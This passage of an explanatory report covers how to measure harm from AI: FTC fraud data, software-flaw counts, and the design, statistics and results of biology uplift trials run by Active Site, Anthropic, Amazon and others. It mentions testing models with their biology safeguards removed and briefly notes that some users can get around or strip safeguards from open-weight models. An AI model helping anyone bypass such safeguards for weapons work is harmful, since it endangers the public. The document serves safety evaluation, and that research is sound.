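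Yearly totals also give too few points for a proper interrupted time series analysis. The FTC series above has four points before ChatGPT and three after. The Nairobi study had 120 monthly figures and cites recommended minimums ranging from three points on each side of the change to 50 in total.

#### Changes in what the FTC counts

Some of the growth before AI came from better data collection. The FTC started including the FBI's complaints in 2020, the year it opened its new reporting website. When losses jumped again in 2021, the FTC's lead data analyst, Paul Witt, told Payments Dive that the causes included the improved website and a rise in criminals impersonating businesses. "We always have new data contributors," he added. If the early growth is partly artificial, projecting it forward overestimates what losses would have been without AI and hides harm that AI may have added.

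The database changed again in 2025, when it gained 70 data sources, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The previous summer's issue mentions about 40 new sources of reports on fake messages demanding unpaid road tolls. Reports of criminals impersonating the government rose by 40 percent in 2025, which the FTC attributes partly to these messages. Losses to these criminals rose much less, by about $130 million, so toll scams explain little of the $3.4 billion increase in total losses.

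A change in victims' willingness to report could matter more. In one study the FTC cites, only 6.7 percent of victims reported the fraud in cases with average losses above $1,000. If that proportion rose to 8.5 percent, reported losses would rise by 27 percent without any additional fraud.

The totals also depend heavily on a small number of very large losses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing more than $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125. In 2024, they were 5 percent of the older people who reported a loss, but they lost 68 percent of the money that group reported losing. The FTC leaves individual losses of $1 million or more out of its yearly totals. If AI helped a criminal take $1.1 million from someone who would otherwise have lost $900,000, the official total would fall.

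Meanwhile, criminals found other ways to reach people and collect money. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020. Among older adults, losses paid in cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2024. AI may have contributed to both increases, by writing messages or faking celebrity endorsements, but criminals would have found social media and cryptocurrency useful without it.

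#### Comparing types of fraud

An analyst might try difference-in-differences within the FTC's data. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to investment scams rose 39 percent, from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion. Losses to impostors rose 19 percent, from $2.95 billion to $3.5 billion, and losses to everything else rose about 16 percent. If AI helped only with investment scams, and losses to these would otherwise have grown by 16 percent too, AI added about $1.3 billion to losses. If AI helped only impostors, perhaps by letting them clone voices, the same calculation gives less than $0.1 billion.

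Neither figure is reliable. Criminals can use a chatbot for almost any fraud, so the comparison group isn't free of AI. Public enthusiasm for something like cryptocurrency could also increase investment scams without affecting fake parcel notices. Monthly data from before 2022 would at least show whether the categories used to grow at the same rate. A comparison with victims whom a particular AI tool reached late, such as speakers of a language it didn't yet support, would be better still.

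### Twice as many software flaws

When analysts can't measure damage directly, they often count something that comes before it, such as software flaws that attackers might exploit. The public catalogue of these flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had a slightly lower count for 2026 and 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to people using AI to search for flaws.

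In February 2026, before the surge, the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 59,427 new entries for the year, according to Quinn's *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*. By November, with almost seven weeks left in the year, the actual count was over 40,000 higher. But Computer Weekly reported that FIRST also gave a 10 percent chance of more than 118,000 entries, partly to account for new technology. The forecast was therefore not a baseline without AI, and the November count was still within its range.

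Some of the increase has little to do with AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck added old flaws to the catalogue. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, too.

VulnCheck says that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. If that share is right for both years, attackers are exploiting roughly 730 more flaws, or about 1,400 of 100,222 compared with about 670 of 48,150.

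The share can mislead in other ways. If 20,000 of this year's entries were old flaws that nobody exploits, the same 1,400 exploited flaws would be 1.75 percent of the rest. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because wider access to CVE numbers inflates only the published count.

Finding more software flaws can also reduce harm, because the flaws already exist and developers can fix only those they know about. Mozilla used AI to find and fix 271 bugs for one release of its Firefox browser. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) warns that more recorded vulnerabilities "do not necessarily mean more risk". *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them.

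Even a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy computers that VulnCheck set up to run OpenEMR, a medical records program. Attackers used eight flaws in more than 1,000 recorded attacks on the decoys over 23 days. VulnCheck added all eight to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, while the US government's list had none of them. Attacks on decoys harm no patients, but they show that attackers are looking for real targets, and an estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR. Each exploited flaw adds one to the count, but a serious break-in at one of these providers could do more damage than hundreds of exploited flaws in software that hardly anyone uses.

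## How an uplift trial is designed

An uplift trial measures the effect of AI directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI system under test and comparing how well they do. The group without it, called the control arm, provides the comparison that fraud reports and vulnerability counts lack. Researchers can't ask anyone to rob someone or build a weapon, so they measure performance on a harmless task instead. Many design choices affect the result.

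The research organisation Active Site ran one unusually well-documented trial near Boston in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 beginners worked in a biology laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

### From the threat to the analysis

The designers first choose which threat to study, including who might cause the harm and how. Active Site chose a beginner working alone who wants to learn the laboratory skills for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The result may not apply to other attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because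 they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they look for people who resemble them in relevant ways. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 81 percent of its participants were undergraduates. Amazon tested one of its models before release by asking 527 people to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) explains that for most of these fields Amazon required at least one college course in the subject but excluded anyone with a degree in it. Too much or too little knowledge can lower measured uplift, because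 people who know a lot may succeed without AI and people who know very little may not notice a chatbot's mistakes.

Participants should also be about as determined as a real attacker. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with experience running these trials and, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, suggest paying participants an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones.

When skilled criminals adopt AI first, the effect of their skill can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Random assignment removes this confounding because skill then differs between the arms only by chance. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician assigned participants to arms using a public source of random numbers. In a small trial, chance can still put more of the talented people in one arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends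 testing participants' subject knowledge and AI skills beforehand and then, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomising separately within groups of similar participants.

In Active Site's trial, both arms could use search engines, scientific databases and YouTube. The AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including two released in the last weeks of the trial. Adding new models kept the trial current, but it meant that the result reflects a changing mixture of models. Using one version throughout would have given a clearer result, but about an older model.

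Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. If only the AI arm had been trained, its members might also have learned some biology, which would have inflated the measured uplift.

The time allowed can also change the result. If it is too short, nearly everyone fails and there is little difference to measure. If it is very long, the control group may work out without AI what a chatbot would have told them early on, so AI would make people faster but not more successful.

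#### The stand-in task

The tasks have to be safe even when a beginner gets them wrong. Active Site used five: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The tasks used unrelated materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, buy supplies or set up a laboratory. The trial would miss any help AI gives with that work. But if most beginners would fail at that work anyway, success at the five tasks overstates what they could do on their own.

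The difficulty of the task also affects whether a trial can detect uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. It recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because an easy one leaves AI little to improve. Most of the pilot's own controls finished, but experts had helped participants who got stuck, which may have replaced some of the help a chatbot would have given. A task can also be too hard. In Active Site's trial, so few people in either arm completed the main sequence that there was little to compare.

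Written tasks, such as Amazon's attack-planning task, are cheaper and can cover weapons that no trial could let participants build. But many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought them highly dubious proxies for a real threat. A chatbot can make a plan more fluent without making it more workable, so a written task may overstate uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work.

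#### Scoring and analysis

Where possible, Active Site used physical measurements to decide who had succeeded. For example, participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, with a set percentage still living each time. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show partial progress, so Active Site also recorded an easier milestone for each task.

Researchers who know which participants used AI might, even unintentionally, score them generously or choose a pass mark that favours one arm. At Active Site, two couriers who took no part in scoring collected the samples and shuffled together those from different arms, and participants worked under pseudonyms. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. The team did not yet know who was in which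 arm, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose the new mark to favour one.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot. Control participants who feel they have missed out may try harder, which lowers measured uplift, or give up, which raises it.

Finally, the researchers should commit to an analysis before they see the results by arm. Otherwise they could try several and report the one with the most striking result. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and a detailed plan before they learned who had used AI. They kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions in the analysis. Dropping them could have biased the result if, for instance, struggling members of the control group were more likely to leave.

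### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines on the laptops and phones it provided and on its network. Controls could read forums such as Reddit but could not post questions. But no filter can remove every web page written with AI. McCaslin and colleagues report that some trials aim to give controls "2023 level online resources", but parts of the internet have changed since then.

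Active Site banned participants from studying the tasks outside its sessions, but such a rule is hard to enforce once they go home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since people are often reluctant to admit breaking rules.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. If 20 percent of the control arm secretly use AI and benefit fully, 6 percent of that arm will succeed. If 20 percent of the AI arm ignore their chatbots, 9 percent of that arm will succeed. The trial then measures a rise of 3 percentage points when the true effect is 5.

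Removing the rule-breakers from the data seems like an obvious remedy, but they may be unusually keen or unusually desperate, so removing them would undo the random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends analysing everyone in their assigned arm, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. As a check, researchers can then divide the measured rise by the difference in AI use between the arms:

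3 points ÷ (80% − 20%) = 5 points

This recovers the true effect here, but it requires accurate records of who used AI. It also assumes that being assigned to an arm affects people only through their use of AI.

Controls can benefit from AI indirectly if someone in the other arm passes on a chatbot's advice. Active Site kept the arms in separate rooms. One careless person can also contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples.

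People who are used to working without AI are also getting harder to find. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. AI habits could bias a trial in either direction. Someone who always studies with a chatbot may be slow with a textbook, so the control arm does worse than it would have before AI. Someone who has already learned some biology from a chatbot may do better. People who depend on AI might also refuse to join a trial that could take it away.

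For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these trials and found that shifting baselines were a recurring concern. One solution they list is to study phased rollouts, in which some people get a new tool before others. Another option is to give the control group the best open-weight model already available, and so measure uplift against a post-AI baseline.

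### Refusals and prompting skill

Ordinary chatbots refuse many questions about weapons, so a trial that uses one measures the model and its safeguards together. Active Site instead used models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

Testing a model with its safeguards on or off can change the measured uplift several times over. If an unrestricted model raises the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, but safeguards prevent four-fifths of participants from getting useful help, then only 6 percent succeed with the safeguards on, and measured uplift falls from 5 points to 1. The 1-point figure is reasonable for people who give up when a chatbot refuses, but the 5-point figure is better for people who can get around the safeguards or remove them from an open-weight model. A harmless stand-in task is also a poor test of safeguards, because they are unlikely to block a request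 for help growing ordinary cells.

Uplift trials measure a model's ability combined with participants' ability to use it, according to a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In that trial, 40 percent of the AI arm never uploaded a picture, although a chatbot might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. More practised users might have gained more. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier chatbot use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, so it is unclear how much practice would have helped. McCaslin and colleagues write that participants can also rely too much on a chatbot and forget that they can still use the internet.

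*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends a third arm in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI does much better alone than people do with its help, they may be asking it poor questions or ignoring good answers. If the results are equally good, people may be copying the AI's work. An AI-only arm is practical for written tasks, but for laboratory work it would require a robot.

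### How many people a trial needs

Two numbers determine how strict a trial is. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is how often it would report a difference if AI had no effect. Power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. If p0 is the success rate without AI and p1 the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each arm is

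(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm.

The table gives this number for other effects and stricter standards.

| Success without AI → with AI | 80% power, 5% significance | 95% power, 5% significance | 80% power, 0.5% significance |
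|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,430 | 2,490 |
| 5% → 10% | 430 | 710 | 730 |
| 5% → 25% | 46 | 76 | 78 |
| 20% → 40% | 78 | 130 | 133 |

Halving the size of the rise more than triples the number of people needed. A doubling is much easier to detect when success is common, as the last row shows. The formula is rough when only two or three successes are expected in an arm, and a real trial would then need somewhat more people.

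Contamination also increases the number of participants a trial needs. If rule-breaking in both arms shrinks the 5-point rise to 3 points, as in the earlier example, the trial needs about 1,200 people per arm.

Few trials are this large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 in each arm, a trial would detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent only about one time in six. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost almost $11 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since most of the costs are fixed, according to METR's author.

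Active Site based its sample size on pilot work but expected too many successes. The team predicted that 18.8 percent of controls and 40.4 percent of the AI arm would complete the main sequence, so about 75 people per arm would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The team tested only for improvement, which takes fewer people than testing for a difference in either direction. Far fewer participants succeeded than predicted. At the controls' actual success rate of roughly 7 percent, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise to roughly 12 percent.

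Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should not rely on formal significance tests at all, and should instead record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. Such records are valuable for working out how AI helps, but without enough people for a comparison, they can't show how often people succeed only because of AI. They also suggest that to study an attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, researchers might start with 100 people in the AI arm, to catch successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. Even then, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes.

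### What "no significant difference" means

Suppose 5 of 100 people in the control group succeed, and 8 of 100 people with AI succeed. The difference is not statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 4.7, so the data are consistent with AI halving the success rate and with AI more than quadrupling it. A newspaper could accurately report that the trial "found no significant uplift", and many readers would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

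For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval is usually more informative than whether the interval includes 1. Suppose a company has decided that a tripling of the success rate would be unacceptable. This trial can't rule out a tripling, but it could if the interval ended at 1.4, even though the result would still not be significant. Conversely, a very large trial might find a significant rise from 5.0 to 5.3 percent and show that a much bigger rise is unlikely. In Active Site's trial, the main result was not significant, but the interval extended to a 2.6-fold increase.

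Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state in advance how much uplift would matter and then test whether the data rule out an uplift that large. These tests also need many participants. If the true success rate is 5 percent with or without AI, a trial needs about 300 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance that its 95 percent confidence interval excludes a rise of 5 percentage points.

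Testing many outcomes can also make uplift appear by chance. If AI has no effect and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5 percent. But the correction makes real effects easier to miss. In a trial with 430 people per arm, the chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would fall from 80 percent to about 50 percent.

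Hong and colleagues did not correct their results on individual tasks for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a separate skill and thought a correction would be too cautious. That is defensible if readers know how many tests there were. A single significant result among several uncorrected ones is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Four proposals for better trials

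Researchers have recently proposed several standards, which differ in purpose and in how much evidence they require.

| Proposal | Main contents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with preliminary advice on uplift trials | No set level |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI in any field | p below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects |
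| Vaccaro and colleagues | A method for measuring harmful uplift | 5% significance, 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple tests |
| Gupta and colleagues | Criteria for planning attacks with four kinds of weapon | Bonferroni-corrected 5% significance and a gain of at least 10% of the scale |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect.

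STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what developers disclose about their tests, so a badly designed test could still score well if fully described. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself. For uplift trials, it advises developers to report how they recruited participants, what training and models they provided, whether safeguards were on, and how they monitored for cheating.

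The other three can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Suppose 22 of 430 controls succeed and 43 of 430 people with AI do, so p is about 0.007. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as evidence of uplift, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Under *Principles and Guidelines*, it would not be strong enough for a new claim, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Amazon's rule applies to experts' ratings of plans, but if it were used here, the 5-point gain would be too small to count, however low p was.

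Amazon's 10 percent requirement can miss large relative increases in the chance of a rare outcome. If experts thought AI raised a plan's chance of success from 2 to 11 percent, the gain would fall short of 10 percentage points, even though the plan had become more than five times as likely to succeed. The rule also requires the same measure to improve both when people use AI to write a new plan and when they use it to revise an old one, so a model that helped only with new plans would not meet it.

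The threshold-exceedance framework checks whether the observed gain is large enough and whether the true gain is probably above zero. Despite its name, it does not calculate the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 10 points, a measured gain of 11 points with an interval from 2 to 20 could pass, although the true gain might be only 2. A gain of 8 points with an interval from −1 to 17 would fail, although the true gain might be well above 10. To rule out a 10-point gain, a company would have to check that the whole interval was below 10.

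The Amazon study also lacked a group that revised its plans without AI. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. People often improve a plan when they return to it, so some of the apparent benefit of AI in revision could have come from having a second day to work on the plans.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If no controls succeed, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible. But in a small trial, a zero can easily be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI were 5 percent, a control group of 20 would have no successes 36 percent of the time.

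One proposal for checking stand-in tasks is to score tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, calculate how similar two tasks are, and test whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. This could show which harmless tasks predict each other. But nobody can ethically measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so researchers would still have to assume that uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on making a weapon.

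Uplift trials are slow, even with these standards. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate the relationship. But there are few trials to learn from, and only five of the nine evaluations they list have a usable uplift ratio. METR's author would run large trials about twice a year and rely on benchmarks in between. That could work for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for an open-weight model.

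## What the biology uplift trials found

The first studies of AI and biological weapons tested planning. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the American research institute RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In an OpenAI study that year, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. GPT-4 is long out of date, and neither study tested whether people could do in a laboratory what they had written down.

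Active Site's eight-week trial did put beginners in a laboratory, and it remains the best evidence on what AI adds there.

### What 153 beginners achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues report this as the trial's main result, with a risk ratio of 0.79 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

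The individual tasks went somewhat better for the AI arm:

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
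| Whole core sequence | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with AI did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 percent against 63 percent) and statistically significant. But that comparison excludes people after random assignment and is one of several the team made, so it is only weak evidence of uplift.

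### How the ratio can be both 0.79 and 1.4

Hong and colleagues also estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This seems to contradict the main result because the two figures are based on different amounts of data from the same 153 people.

The ratio of 0.79 is very weak evidence about whether AI helps, because it depends on only nine successes. If one more person with AI had completed the core sequence and one fewer person without it, the ratio would have been 1.23.

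The 1.42 figure uses all five tasks, which had 279 successes in total. Suppose a school gives half its pupils a tutor, and only nine pupils pass the hardest exam, four with the tutor and five without. That result wouldn't show that the tutor did harm. If the tutored pupils did a little better in four of the five subjects, the tutor probably helped somewhat.

Hong and colleagues made this kind of inference with a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each task. They assumed that the effects are similar, so the model moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest where there are few data. The model also accounts for some people being good at everything, so that one talented person's five successes don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. The 1.42 comes from the model's prediction of the effect on a similar task that nobody in the trial attempted.

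The same model estimates that AI's effect on the core sequence is a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78 percent probability that AI helped at all. That probability is about 85 percent for a typical task. If 6.6 percent of beginners would complete the sequence without AI, a ratio of 1.32 means that 8.7 percent would complete it with AI, or about two more people in every hundred.

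Each range around a pooled figure is a credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The two headline estimates are compatible because each lies within the other's range. Both ranges end at 2.62 by coincidence.

The pooled estimate is probably the better guess at the size of the effect, but it has two weaknesses. The team designed the analysis after seeing the results, although four versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The analysis also relies on the tasks being alike. Measuring small volumes, the easiest task, accounted for 122 of the 279 successes, while the AI arm did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which was necessary to complete the core sequence.

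Neither figure excludes the possibility that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no help. Both make it unlikely that those models tripled beginners' chances.

### Earlier starts and faster learning

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm had completed the step. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA.

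This is less conclusive than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task is also missing from every later step, so a difference in how many people start can reappear at each one. In a second model, which compared how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

AI had its clearest effect on speed. Over the trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. They also passed the test of measuring small volumes sooner. Hong and colleagues argue that getting further matters even for people who don't finish, because those who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually.

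That is plausible, but in a longer trial the AI arm's lead might have turned into more completed sequences, or the control arm might have caught up. An attacker with no deadline would gain less from a head start than someone who had to finish in two months.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) predicted how many beginners would complete the core sequence. On average, they expected 12 percent to complete it without AI and 27 percent with it. In the trial, 6.6 percent completed it without AI and 5.2 percent with it.

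The trial's confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9, which clearly excludes the forecast rise of 15 points. But the forecast rise from 12 to 27 percent is a 2.25-fold increase, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, but they could still have been roughly right about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

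According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured how often beginners succeeded without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. A low success rate is reassuring about what beginners can do alone, but it also leaves more room for a better model to raise that rate.

### Much larger gains on a computer

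While Active Site was testing people in a laboratory, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) were testing them on a computer for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on programming and long design tasks, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

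Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy of 5 percent, for example, means odds of 5 to 95. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a risk ratio of about 3.5. That is still a large effect, and much larger than any found in Active Site's laboratory.

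On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, beginners scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Specialists who used the internet but no AI scored 22 percent. Beginners with AI also beat specialists on two of the three other tests that allowed the comparison, though the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The AI models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while beginners with AI scored 25 percent. So a high score does not necessarily mean that a person has learned anything. Someone can do well by copying the chatbot's answers, and would do even better by copying more of them, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the procedure.

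In one long virology task, people with AI did no better, scoring 53 percent compared with 58 percent for those without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's contribution to such a task may be finding the right source. But this is weak evidence, because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the chatbots refused some requests.

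Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model quality cannot explain why AI more than tripled accuracy in one trial and had at most a modest effect in the other. Much of the difference must come from the tasks, and some may come from how people used the models.

The small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which used an older OpenAI model, looks more favourable to AI than Active Site's trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people with AI finished a three-day laboratory task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. But if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group finished on a second attempt. Staff had also helped people who got stuck.

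### Better plans that would still fail

AI companies have mostly tested people on written plans. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

In that trial, which Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. People with basic internet resources averaged 25 percent of the marks, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as many. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42 percent.

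The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write fuller and more accurate plans, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have carried them out. A plan with 2.53 times the marks is not 2.53 times as likely to work. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, and a plan with a fatal flaw fails whether it earns 25 percent of the marks or 63 percent.

Anthropic had decided that an increase of up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable and that an increase of at least fivefold would create significant additional risk. But since the control group averaged 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold increase. Although 2.53 was below the lower limit, Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 protections.

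Anthropic then tested people with more training. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology trial, and in April 2026 the company published a similar one with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure.

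| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even the best plan written with Mythos Preview contained two fatal mistakes. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes per plan notable.

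The comparison between models is less reliable. People using Opus 4.6 made more fatal mistakes than people using the older Opus 4.5, which would be surprising if the numbers closely tracked the models' abilities. The earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later groups had three, which may explain part of the gap. With only ten people in each group, chance may explain the rest.

On average, Mythos Preview also did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, which matches the finding by Zhang and colleagues that adding a person did not improve the average result. Anthropic warns that writing even a perfect plan is far from carrying it out, since the work is difficult for experts too.

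### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

One explanation for the modest results in Active Site's laboratory is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner may not recognise healthy cells even after a chatbot has described them. Participants in both arms of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey such skills better than text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

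A more knowledgeable chatbot may add little risk if the main obstacle is missing hands-on skill, but it could add a lot if the main obstacle is bad advice. In that case, the 2025 results would already be out of date.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, present evidence that LLMs gave novices bad advice. They worked on a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that focused on assembling DNA. Participants had to plan this task at a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, before doing any work by hand.

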